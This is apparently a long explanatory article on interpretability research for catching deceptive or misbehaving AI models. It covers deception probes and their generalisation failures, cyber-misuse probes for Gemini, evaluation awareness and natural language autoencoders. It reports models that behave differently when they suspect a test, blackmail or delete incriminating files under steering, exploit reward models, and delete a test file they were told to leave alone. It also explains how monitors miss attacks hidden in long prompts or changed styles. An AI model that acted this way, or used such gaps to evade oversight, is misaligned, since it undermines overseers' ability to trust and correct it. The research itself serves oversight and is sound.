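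The new probe did better because its training data separated truth from obedience. Besides plain facts, the data included questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly. Each question came with a true and a false answer, labelled by correctness rather than obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that a probe trained this way should be expected to pass the obedience test, but it also improved on the character answers. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, an earlier probe passed all three of the study's confounder tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

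A monitor most needs to catch spontaneous lies, which are those nobody asked the model to tell. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.98 on Llama 3.3 70B, but those figures pool spontaneous lies with another kind of deceptive response. At the threshold used, the detector caught only 9 per cent of the spontaneous lies on the smaller model and 2 per cent on the larger one. The paper attributes this to the subtlety of the missed lies and does not conclude that the detector is broken. Even so, someone who saw only the pooled AUROC would not know that the detector missed almost all the spontaneous lies.

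### One probe or several?

Deception includes bluffing, concealment, forgery and telling someone what they want to hear, and a model may represent these in different ways. Natarajan and colleagues wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, along with other pairs that varied only the general wording. They trained a probe on each pair and tested every probe on ten datasets of replies from Gemma 2 9B.

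| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's original instructions | 0.689 | |
| The single best probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| The best deception-type probe for each dataset | 0.797 | +0.108 |

The original probe did much worse here than in Apollo's study. On sandbagging, it scored 0.518, barely better than guessing, while Apollo reported more than 0.96 on tests that included sandbagging. The model here was smaller and gave different replies, so a good result on one model does not show that the same method will work on another.

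A developer could achieve the gain of 0.108 if they knew in advance which probe suits each dataset. Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probes after seeing the results, which makes those probes look better than they are. They therefore generated new examples of each type of deception and tested the matching probe on them. It beat the original probe in 12 of 16 cases and ranked in the top three in eight. Knowing the type of deception helps in choosing a probe, but it doesn't reliably identify the best one.

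To find out which training choices mattered, they trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and selections of tokens. An analysis of variance attributed 70.6 per cent of the variation in the probes' scores to the instruction pair, 2.7 per cent to the layer, 2.5 per cent to the facts and 0.6 per cent to the tokens. Repeating the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B gave 71.0 per cent for the instructions. These shares depend on the range of options tested, and the study compared only three layers of Gemma. Still, replacing facts about whales with facts about history is unlikely to make a probe much more general, because the instructions have much more influence over what it learns to detect.

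Kumar found that a probe trained on one type of deception can rank replies in the wrong order on another. On Gemma 3 27B, a probe trained on false answers that the model was instructed to give scored 0.147 on a benchmark of models contradicting their own beliefs. It ranked honest replies as more deceptive than deceptive ones about 85 per cent of the time. Retraining the probe at the layer that suited the new dataset did not improve transfer on average.

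### A change of style

Kumar also told the models to write in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a child and a robot, while still being honest or deceptive. His probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on plain answers, but the average across the eight styles was 0.759 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 on the 27-billion-parameter one. He thinks the larger model follows style instructions more faithfully, and so loses more of the cues the probe had learned.

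In a second experiment, he added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four. The table compares the average AUROC on those unseen styles.

| Model | Plain training, first experiment | Plain training, second experiment | Style-varied training, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

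Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the collapse, but the middle column makes this less clear. He used a different layer of the larger model in the second experiment, and the plain probe already reached 0.921 there. Most of the recovery from 0.485 therefore came with the change of layer. Training on varied styles added about 0.06 on each model. This is still a useful gain, since it reduced the share of pairs that the probe ranked wrongly on the larger model from 7.9 to 1.7 per cent. But the new probes may only have become better at recognising a deceptive instruction in different styles.

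### Finding the part of a probe that transfers

A probe combines many directions in activation space, and some of them may transfer to new text even if the probe as a whole does not. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) examines this in Llama 3.1 8B. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on Apollo's role-play scenarios and tested them on its insider-trading and sandbagging data.

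Yoo and Skapars first found the 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. If *p*ₖ is one of these directions, *z*ₖ = *p*ₖ·*x* measures how far an activation *x* lies along it. A probe can use all 100 of these numbers or only a subset, called a subspace. To find out how well a subset could do, they added one component at a time, always the one that most improved detection on labelled examples from the new dataset. They fitted the probe's weights on role-play data alone. Between 8 and 15 components were enough on average.

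| New dataset | Role-play probe on all activations | Components chosen by description | Components chosen with labelled examples | Probe trained on the new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

(On a third dataset, in which the model confirms its earlier account of the trading, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874 and left little room for improvement.)

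The role-play data therefore contained a direction that works well on insider trading, but ordinary training did not find it. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily did not transfer well, apparently because they captured surface features of the role-play scenarios.

Descriptions of the components were a better guide to which ones would generalise. A language model read the eight texts with the highest and the eight with the lowest value on each component, described the contrast and rated how likely it was to generalise. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that twice received the highest rating that any component received. This selection used no examples from the new datasets, and it closed 78 per cent of the gap between the ordinary probe and the best subset on insider trading, and 25 per cent on sandbagging. Labels written by a language model have a mixed record,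 but here they helped to predict which parts of a probe would work on new datasets. The evidence comes from one model and one training set, and nobody changed the components to check that they represent what was described.

### What the repairs show

A probe may fail on new text because the model doesn't represent the property there in a form that a linear probe can read, or because the probe learned the wrong direction even though the information is present. Several of these results support the second explanation. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each of their ten datasets and tested them on the rest, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine. The original probe had averaged 0.689 on the same datasets. The failures must therefore come at least partly from the training data, as with the answerability probe that did well on SQuAD but badly on questions about celebrities.

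A probe trained on the new text may learn that text's own shortcuts, so a high score does not prove that the model represents deception. Yoo and Skapars's result is more informative because the probe's weights came from role-play data, so a shortcut would have to work in both settings to explain it.

Larger training sets also help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including conversations, games and agents at work, and labelled each by whether it contained a statement the model should know to be false. They tested probes trained on these transcripts on agents instructed to pursue a hidden task alongside the user's. Performance kept rising as the training set grew from 3,000 to about 153,000 transcripts, with no sign of levelling off. Every training set drew equally on all 28 sources, so the experiment shows that more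 examples help but doesn't test whether more variety does. Most of the transcripts are artificial, and Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may still be a problem in realistic use.

### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyber-attacks. This work informed the probes that Google then deployed in a commercial product. The property is different from deception, but the probes work in the same way. The harmless test data included real user traffic with personal details removed.

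The simplest probe, which averages its score over all the tokens in a prompt, missed 13.69 per cent of short attack requests (under 10,000 tokens). Kramár and colleagues made long prompts by placing a request before, after or among computer code, for a total of close to a million tokens. The same probe missed 99.13 per cent of the attack requests in these long prompts.

The averaging explains much of this, and it can also hide a brief spike in an emotion vector during a long transcript. A 200-token request in a 900,000-token prompt makes up only about 0.02 per cent of the average, so the probe may respond to the request exactly as it would in a short prompt and still not raise an alarm.

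Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem, but a long prompt then gives the probe many more chances to fire by accident. Kramár and colleagues compared several compromises. The table gives error rates as percentages.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.69 | 63.32 | 99.13 | 0.5 |
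| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37 | 5.41 | 1.73 | 13.55 |
| Attention probe | 9.98 | 35.91 | 87.88 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9.40 | 29.34 | 1.34 | 1.17 |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.58 | 26.25 | 3.03 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.58 | 13.51 | 6.06 | 0.7 |

An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight. Training it on long prompts reduced its miss rate from 87.88 to 1.34 per cent, but took 22 times as much compute. Taking the highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens worked nearly as well without any long training prompts. Since this second fix changes how the probe combines its scores, it shows that a failure can also arise after the probe has read the activations.

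The ten-token version still missed about a quarter of the conversations that become malicious over several turns, although its training data included such conversations. No detector did best on every kind of prompt.

The false-positive rate also depended on what users asked. The ten-token version raised alarms on 0.7 per cent of short, ordinary prompts but on 6.71 per cent of harmless questions about cybersecurity. A company whose customers are mostly security professionals could see nearly ten times as many false alarms as it would expect from the first figure. These tests are closer to real use than simple paired statements are. However, experts wrote the short attacks, software generated the long and multi-turn ones, and the study gives no error rates from the deployed system.

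### When true cases are rare

Suppose a deception probe has 95 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate, and one conversation in 10,000 involves deception. A million conversations include 100 deceptive ones, of which the probe flags 95. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 honest ones, or 9,999. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged conversations are deceptive, so the probe's precision is 0.94 per cent.

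For recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and a share π of true cases,

precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)).

| Share of conversations that are deceptive | Precision with 1% false positives | Precision with 3% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 49.0% | 24.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 0.32% |

The probe is the same in every row of a column, but its precision depends on how common deception is. Its alarms are nearly always right on a balanced test set, while more than 99 in 100 are false when deception is rare. AUROC does not reflect this difference, because it compares one deceptive case with one honest case however common each is. A rise in the false positive rate from 1 to 3 per cent, which a change of subject or style could easily cause, hardly matters on the balanced test set but cuts precision to a third in the last row.

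If one conversation in 10,000 is dishonest, then for half the alarms to be correct, the probe could flag only about one honest conversation in 10,500, a false-positive rate of about 0.0095 per cent. Confirming such a low rate would take tens of thousands of honest conversations. A stricter threshold could reduce false alarms, but it would also lower recall.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out long everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and used a language model to judge whether the agents' reports matched what they had done. They then replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. On transcripts from Gemini agents, the probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979.

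| False-positive rate per neutral turn | Transcripts with false claims caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

With only 37 positive cases, the exact percentages are uncertain. The probe was also applied to another model's account of events, not to the activations of the agent that made the false claim, so a probe on the agent itself might do better or worse. Still, despite its excellent AUROC, the probe missed four in five cases at a false-positive rate about 100 times the rate at which half its alarms would be correct. That rate is also per turn, so false alarms can add up over a long task.

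Low precision is less of a problem if an alarm leads only to a second check. In the example of a million conversations, a language model would have to read about 1 per cent of them to review every alarm. Kramár and colleagues use a similar arrangement, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and Gemini handles the uncertain ones. Sending 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the uncertainty was wide. When setting thresholds, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, because real attacks are rare. The second check can remove false alarms, but attacks that the probe confidently classifies as harmless never reach it.

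## What if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test?

A company that deploys a probe can run it on ordinary traffic, see how often it raises false alarms and adjust the threshold. This would reveal most of the failures described so far, because they come from changes in the text and the model doesn't react to being checked. With evaluation awareness, the test itself can change the behaviour that researchers want to measure, because the model may behave better if it recognises that somebody is probably testing it. Writing more tests may not help, since the model may recognise those too.

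If a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, a label can be accurate for the test prompts but wrong for open-ended use. Similarly, some people's blood pressure rises whenever a doctor measures it, so a correct reading is a poor guide to their blood pressure at home.

Because of this problem, Sofroniew and colleagues ran their blackmail test on an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a copy saved partway through training), so they found the large steering effects in a slightly different model from the one people use. Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, in scenarios about blackmail, murder and financial crime. In the system card, quoted by the software developer Willison, Anthropic explains that the model often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, so its behaviour there might not reflect how it would act in real situations.

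### Three ways to be wrong about use

Suppose a model refuses to blackmail anyone in a test while a feature labelled "ethical caution" is active, but commits blackmail in real use. There are at least three possible explanations.

| What differs in use | How this could happen | What the researchers got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The feature's meaning | It responds to contrived plots, which call for caution in tests but also occur in crime novels | The label |
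| How often the feature is active | It does represent caution, but the model was cautious because it suspected a test | The forecast of the model's behaviour |
| Which features matter | It is as active as before, but features that were inactive in the test now determine the outcome | The assumption that watching this feature is enough |

A feature's activity can mean different things in tests and in ordinary use. Researchers labelled one feature in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* "fake or suspicious content" because it was active on false statements and made-up terms in ordinary documents, and because it made words such as "fraud" more likely. In tests, Anthropic treats its activity as a sign that the model recognises a contrived scenario. But a user who pastes in a phishing email and asks whether it is genuine might activate the same feature without the model treating the conversation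 as a test.

A feature's label can remain correct even if the feature is active more or less often in open-ended use than on test prompts. Anthropic expected refusals based on suspicion of a test to be rare in deployment, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Out of Alignment*. A feature that contributes to those refusals would then rarely be active in use.

Evidence that other features drive the behaviour outside tests is harder to get, because somebody has to catch the model misbehaving in use and examine its activations at that moment. If the behaviour depends on something that emotion vectors don't capture, as Peiris suggests may be true of concealment, an emotion monitor could give the same readings as it did in the test.

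### What happened when researchers suppressed the recognition

In the study in the Sonnet 4.5 system card, Anthropic first examined how feature activity changed during training. It trained an SAE on one snapshot of the model and used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model on several collections of text. Four of the collections contained scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting incriminating files. On all four, the feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" was among the five whose activity had grown most, and on two it ranked first. On one of those two, the researchers measured only the prompts, so the feature can't have been reacting to the model's own remarks about a test. On ordinary documents, feature activity had hardly changed.

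The same comparison shows how uncertain such labels are. The feature whose activity had grown most on the financial crime scenarios had the human-written label "Sexual/NSFW roleplay". Those scenarios seem unlikely to have been sexual, so the feature probably responds to roleplay more generally.

The researchers then steered the model away from 14 directions connected with fiction, pretence or testing. Ten were SAE features, and four were concept vectors made from pairs of prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. The table gives the results for the final model as percentages of responses. A misaligned action here means taking the bait, for example by deleting the files.

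| Scenarios | Voiced suspicion, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, most effective direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial temptations (100 prompts) | over 80 | 0 | 8 to 9 |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100 | 0 | a few |
| Financial crime | 10 | 0 | 0 |

On the artificial temptations, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model voice suspicion less often, but only some of them led to misaligned actions. As a control, the researchers steered away from ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength, which reduced voiced suspicion by less and led to no misaligned actions. Even with the most effective direction suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which did so on about 11 per cent of the same prompts without steering. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering and in some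 cases misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4.

Recognising the test therefore seems to explain part of the model's good behaviour in some tests and none of it in others. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test may remind the model to pay more attention to its ethical principles. This fits the steering results, in which the model misbehaved mostly by complying with harmful instructions, not by pursuing its own goals.

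The vectors might also represent ethical behaviour as well as recognition of a test, in which case suppressing them would weaken both. Anthropic thinks this is less likely, because the prompts used to build the concept vectors don't mention good or bad conduct, but it cannot rule it out. Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one run, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without the deliberation that usually comes before such an act.

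Evidence from unsteered behaviour is weaker. Anthropic collected 1,000 responses to the artificial temptations, again from an earlier snapshot, because the final model produced too few responses that didn't voice suspicion. Among the snapshot's responses that didn't, the activity of four features, including "fake or suspicious content", separated good from bad behaviour only slightly better than chance, so someone watching these features in use could not predict much from them.

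Later models have shown similar effects. Anthropic suppressed vectors for being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The model became more willing to help with misuse, but deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. In Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, some of it unvoiced.

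If models came to recognise tests more often and mention it less, anyone who reads only transcripts would have a problem. The blogger thezvi predicted this for later Opus models in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The prediction that they would mention it less has not held up so far. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi notes that this model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than its recent predecessors. Data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite, but Anthropic seemed confident that this result was wrong.

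### A separate description for every activation

For the suppression experiments, researchers had to decide which directions might represent recognition of a test. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, do not need such a list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study and train them to turn an activation into text and back:

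1. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. The distance between the original and the rebuilt activation trains both copies. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller distance.

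If *V* is the verbalizer, *R* the reconstructor and *h* an activation, training minimises

*L* = mean of ‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖².

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report quality as the share of variation explained,

1 − *L* / (mean of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. This is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average and 1 for a perfect one. An SAE makes the same kind of round trip, but through a list of feature activities instead of text.

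At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation as input. The team therefore began by training both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be attending to at a given point in a text. This step alone explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variation, and further training raised that to 60 to 80 per cent. The descriptions therefore start out as imitations of one model's guesses about what activations contain, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

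The label of an SAE feature has to fit every activation in which the feature takes part, including those in conversations nobody has seen yet, whereas an NLA description has to fit only one activation. NLAs therefore don't need a fixed label to transfer from test prompts to open-ended use. The verbalizer still has to generalise, because about 95 per cent of its training text resembled web pages and books, while researchers mostly want to use it on conversations and long tasks. Its training also rewards sentences that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true.

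### The unexpected Russian replies

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the message mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" does not seem to have triggered the switch. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne".

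They then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model used it, and hardly mentioned any other foreign language. The model seemed to treat the user as someone whose first language was not English. This suggested that someone had translated foreign prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. The team later found such training examples.

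The case is persuasive because the descriptions led to a prediction that the team could check outside the model, in its training data. A fixed list of labels probably wouldn't have helped, since nobody would have thought to include "user is secretly a Russian speaker". However, the training data confirms only the theme of the descriptions and doesn't verify every sentence in them.

### How accurate are the descriptions?

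The verbalizer's descriptions often get individual details wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lists among its limitations a description of a rhyming couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, which wrongly included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as a quotation from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and compare each with the text that produced the activation. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, the description got the subject right but named a source that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, although the reconstructor's activations kept improving.

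Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also made the rebuilt activation worse, on average, than deleting a false one, but this measure was too noisy to judge individual claims by. The team recommends reading descriptions for their themes and confirming anything important by another method.

They also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code, in which the words carry information that the reconstructor can use but a reader can't see. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

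Other interpretability methods sometimes agree with the descriptions. In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on its own result. An analysis of how SAE features influenced the answer pointed to the same explanation.

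The claim-by-claim checks all cover claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can look up. A claim that the model "suspects a test" is about the model itself, so there is no text to compare it with. The verbalizer might be more or less accurate about such claims than about quotations.

A further experiment shows both the method's promise and this difficulty. Researchers trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. For instance, it put chocolate into recipes because invented research papers in its training data claimed that reward models prefer this. An AI auditor then had to find out why it had these odd habits. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3 per cent without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.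 SAE features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not that they were all attempts to exploit reward models.

The NLA's descriptions included information that was not in its own training text, which contained none of the invented research. But its verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it already contained information about that research. If an activation represented only chocolate in a recipe, the verbalizer might have added the reason from that information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could in principle infer more than the activation represents.

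### Suspicion in tests and in real use

To measure evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, the team picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. Another language model then checked whether each description referred to a test. A transcript counted as aware if at least one description did.

| Source of the transcripts | Transcripts that count as aware |
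|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems | 26% |
| Test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Real conversations on claude.ai, shared with users' consent | under 1% |

The two Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions reflected that topic rather than any suspicion of being tested. Taking this as the level of noise, the team found that ten of its 16 tests exceeded 5 per cent. In seven of those ten, the model never said it suspected a test.

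These figures depend heavily on the rule that one positive description is enough to count a transcript. If the grader wrongly flags one description in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent, of transcripts that contain no real suspicion. With five errors per 1,000, the figure is about 22 per cent. The low rate on real conversations shows that such errors are very rare on ordinary text, but tests are written differently, and a slightly higher error rate on them could account for a good part of the gap. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent, but this sample is too small to rule out an error rate of five per 1,000.

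Anthropic made a similar comparison for Mythos Preview, using only the activation at the colon just before each of the model's turns. After Anthropic removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing, 7.6 per cent of turns in automated audits showed evaluation awareness, mostly unvoiced, and another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. In 465 transcripts of internal coding work, only 7 of about 2,700 turns (0.3 per cent) showed any awareness. When counted by conversation instead of by turn, unvoiced awareness appeared in about 29 per cent of conversations. It also appeared in most complete investigations, although some of these ended with a debriefing that discussed the test openly.

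For both models, suspicion of a test is much more common in tests than in use. This is direct evidence that a feature can be active more often in one setting than in the other. A researcher who used audits to estimate how often an "evaluation awareness" feature is active would greatly overestimate its activity on routine coding. Anthropic cautions that higher-stakes real situations may raise suspicion more often than routine coding does.

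### Is "suspects a test" a label too?

One objection, which seems right, is that a description of suspected testing is itself a label that somebody has to check like any other. To get a percentage, the grader has to sort the verbalizer's free-form descriptions into "aware" and "not aware". The "aware" category has a precision and a recall, and both may differ between tests and open-ended use.

The category also counts a remark that a problem follows the format of SWE-bench as awareness. But a model can recognise a well-known set of problems without concluding that anyone is watching its behaviour. "Recognises the format of a benchmark" would be a safer label for many of the programming cases, and that label gives no reason to predict that the model behaves differently in use.

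The descriptions may also miss test awareness. In the blackmail test, they showed it less often than the model's responses stated it. Sampling only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long explains part of this gap, but even descriptions of tokens right next to an explicit statement of suspicion didn't mention it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues answer the objection by varying how strongly the model should suspect a test and checking whether the measure changes to match. Besides comparing tests with real use, they steered the model towards or away from recognising a test in six evaluations, and the measure rose and fell as expected. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from somebody who had just made the compound in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same in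 all eleven, though several of the differences could have been due to chance.

These results make it unlikely that the descriptions of suspicion are invented, but they are weaker evidence of what the descriptions refer to. Rewriting a prompt removes the look of an exam, so a verbalizer that responded only to style would also pass this check. The activations that the verbalizer read probably contained the steering vectors, so it may only have described what the researchers had added. The researchers treat the measure as a way to compare conditions. A rate of 20 per cent does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20 per cent of the time.

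Agreement with an independent measure would support the verbalizer's descriptions, but so far the evidence of agreement is mixed. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also built a probe from prompts that did or did not present a situation as a test. Its readings correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's, so the two were often measuring different things under the same label. In another case, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about a tenth of the tokens, but no SAE feature for graders was active. Anthropic trusted the descriptions because they were so persistent, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned such a feature. That may be correct, but the descriptions all came from one verbalizer, so their persistence is not independent confirmation.

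*Construct validity* means that a measure captures what its name claims. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the related concern that agreement among that model's evaluators may reflect shared assumptions, because they came largely from the same model family. The same could be true of NLAs for Claude, where Claude models supplied the first summaries, the verbalizer and the judge of its claims.

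Asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test has two drawbacks, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The question can prompt the model to draw a conclusion that it may not have drawn at the time, and the answer is only useful if the model is honest. A verbalizer partly avoids the first problem because it receives a single activation rather than the whole conversation.

Using NLAs also takes far too much computation for routine monitoring. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every activation at one layer of the half-million-token coding session would take roughly 250 million tokens. The team finds it impractical to describe every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Anyone who wants to monitor whole conversations as they happen still needs probes or features with fixed labels, and can use NLAs only to examine selected passages.

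## If changing a feature changes behaviour in a test, does the feature explain behaviour elsewhere?

Suppressing some of the directions connected with recognising a test made Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave on Anthropic's artificial temptations, but never in the financial crime scenarios. Someone who had run only the financial crime scenarios would have concluded that these directions made no difference. In both cases the researchers changed the model's activations and measured the effect, which is stronger evidence than watching a feature's activity, but no one could have predicted either result from the other.

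Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should describe such results in the language of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies when we can conclude from data that one thing causes another. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which sorts questions by the kind of evidence needed to answer them.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

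The ladder has three levels, which Joshi and colleagues illustrate with a model that refuses some requests.

| Level | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | An observer can read refusal from this layer | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations make the model refuse? | Changing them here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
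| Counterfactual | A jailbreak worked on one prompt. What change in the activations would have made the model refuse? | On this run, that change would have caused a refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

Let *h* be the activation at some layer and *y* be whether the model refuses. Researchers can test whether *h* is associated with refusal by comparing *p*(*y* | *h*) with *p*(*y*). To test whether *h* affects refusal, they intervene and compare *p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h̃*)) with *p*(*y*), where "do" means that they set *h* to a value *h̃*. These tests can give different results. If an earlier layer responds to harmful wording and affects both *h* and the answer by separate routes, *h* can predict refusal very well even though changing *h* doesn't affect whether the model refuses.

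The difference between an intervention and a counterfactual is clearest in medicine, where nobody can both give a drug to a patient and withhold it from the same patient on the same day. With a language model, researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, which makes the two look much closer. Joshi and colleagues still distinguish them, because a counterfactual also requires an account of what stays fixed, which ordinary reruns don't supply. They say it is an open question when the two give the same answer. If a model always picks its most probable next token, a rerun seems to show what the activation contributed on that prompt. But it doesn't show whether the model would have refused if it had represented the request as harmful, because the change may have altered more than that representation.

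SAEs and auto-interpretation provide evidence of association. Other sets of features might reconstruct the activations as well as those an SAE finds. A good label predicts when a feature is active, but neither the explainer nor the judge changes anything in the model. Circuit discovery and steering provide evidence from intervention. In circuit discovery, the search for a small set of components that accounts for a behaviour, researchers ablate the components and see the behaviour change on the prompts they chose.

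In a pilot study by Joshi and colleagues, 41 per cent of claims could be read as one level above the method, such as calling a set of components "the circuit" after an intervention. Another 12 per cent could be read as two levels above, such as saying that a model "encodes" something after training a probe. Language models annotated the claims, and the researchers warn against treating these figures as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

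### The quantity somebody wants and the quantity they measure

An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer a question. A developer who plans to suppress a feature in a product might choose as the estimand the resulting change in refusal rate over next month's conversations. An experiment usually measures something else, such as the change in refusal rate over 200 test prompts. Writing down both quantities makes the difference clear.

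An equivalence class is a set of explanations that the available evidence cannot tell apart. For the "desperate" vector, the stories did not distinguish desperation from urgency or shortage of money, so all three were in the same class. Similarly, the label "formality" might fit an "honesty" feature just as well if the honest texts used to find it were also the formal ones. To separate the two, researchers need texts in which one varies without the other. Joshi and colleagues compare this to using a magnet to tell apart two iron filings that look and weigh the same, only one of which is magnetised.

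Circuits can be ambiguous in the same way. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs, then looked for small sets of components that kept the answers right when the rest were ablated. An ordinary model and one with three-quarters of its weights set to zero seemed to use largely the same attention heads, as long as a fixed rule broke ties between equally ranked heads. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell sharply. The connections between components overlapped little, in some cases hardly more than chance. Whether the two models "share a circuit" therefore depended on how ties were broken and whether heads or connections were compared, which a reader could not tell from the headline claim.

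### Why the mix of prompts matters

Most reported intervention effects are averages. For steering towards refusal, the average effect is

E₍ₓ~ₚ₎ [ P(refuse | do(*h* := *h* + α*v*), *x*) − P(refuse | *x*) ],

where *x* is a prompt and *p* is the distribution from which the prompts come. A different *p* can give a different effect, even if the model, the direction *v* and the strength α stay the same.

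In a hypothetical case, steering a feature raises the refusal rate by 40 percentage points on direct requests for something harmful but does not change it on requests framed as role-play.

| Setting | Direct requests | Role-play requests | Average rise in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 90% | 10% | 36 points |
| Balanced set | 50% | 50% | 20 points |
| Real use | 10% | 90% | 4 points |

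A paper could correctly report that steering raises refusals by 36 points on the test set, but a developer who relied on that figure for open-ended use would overestimate the effect by a factor of nine.

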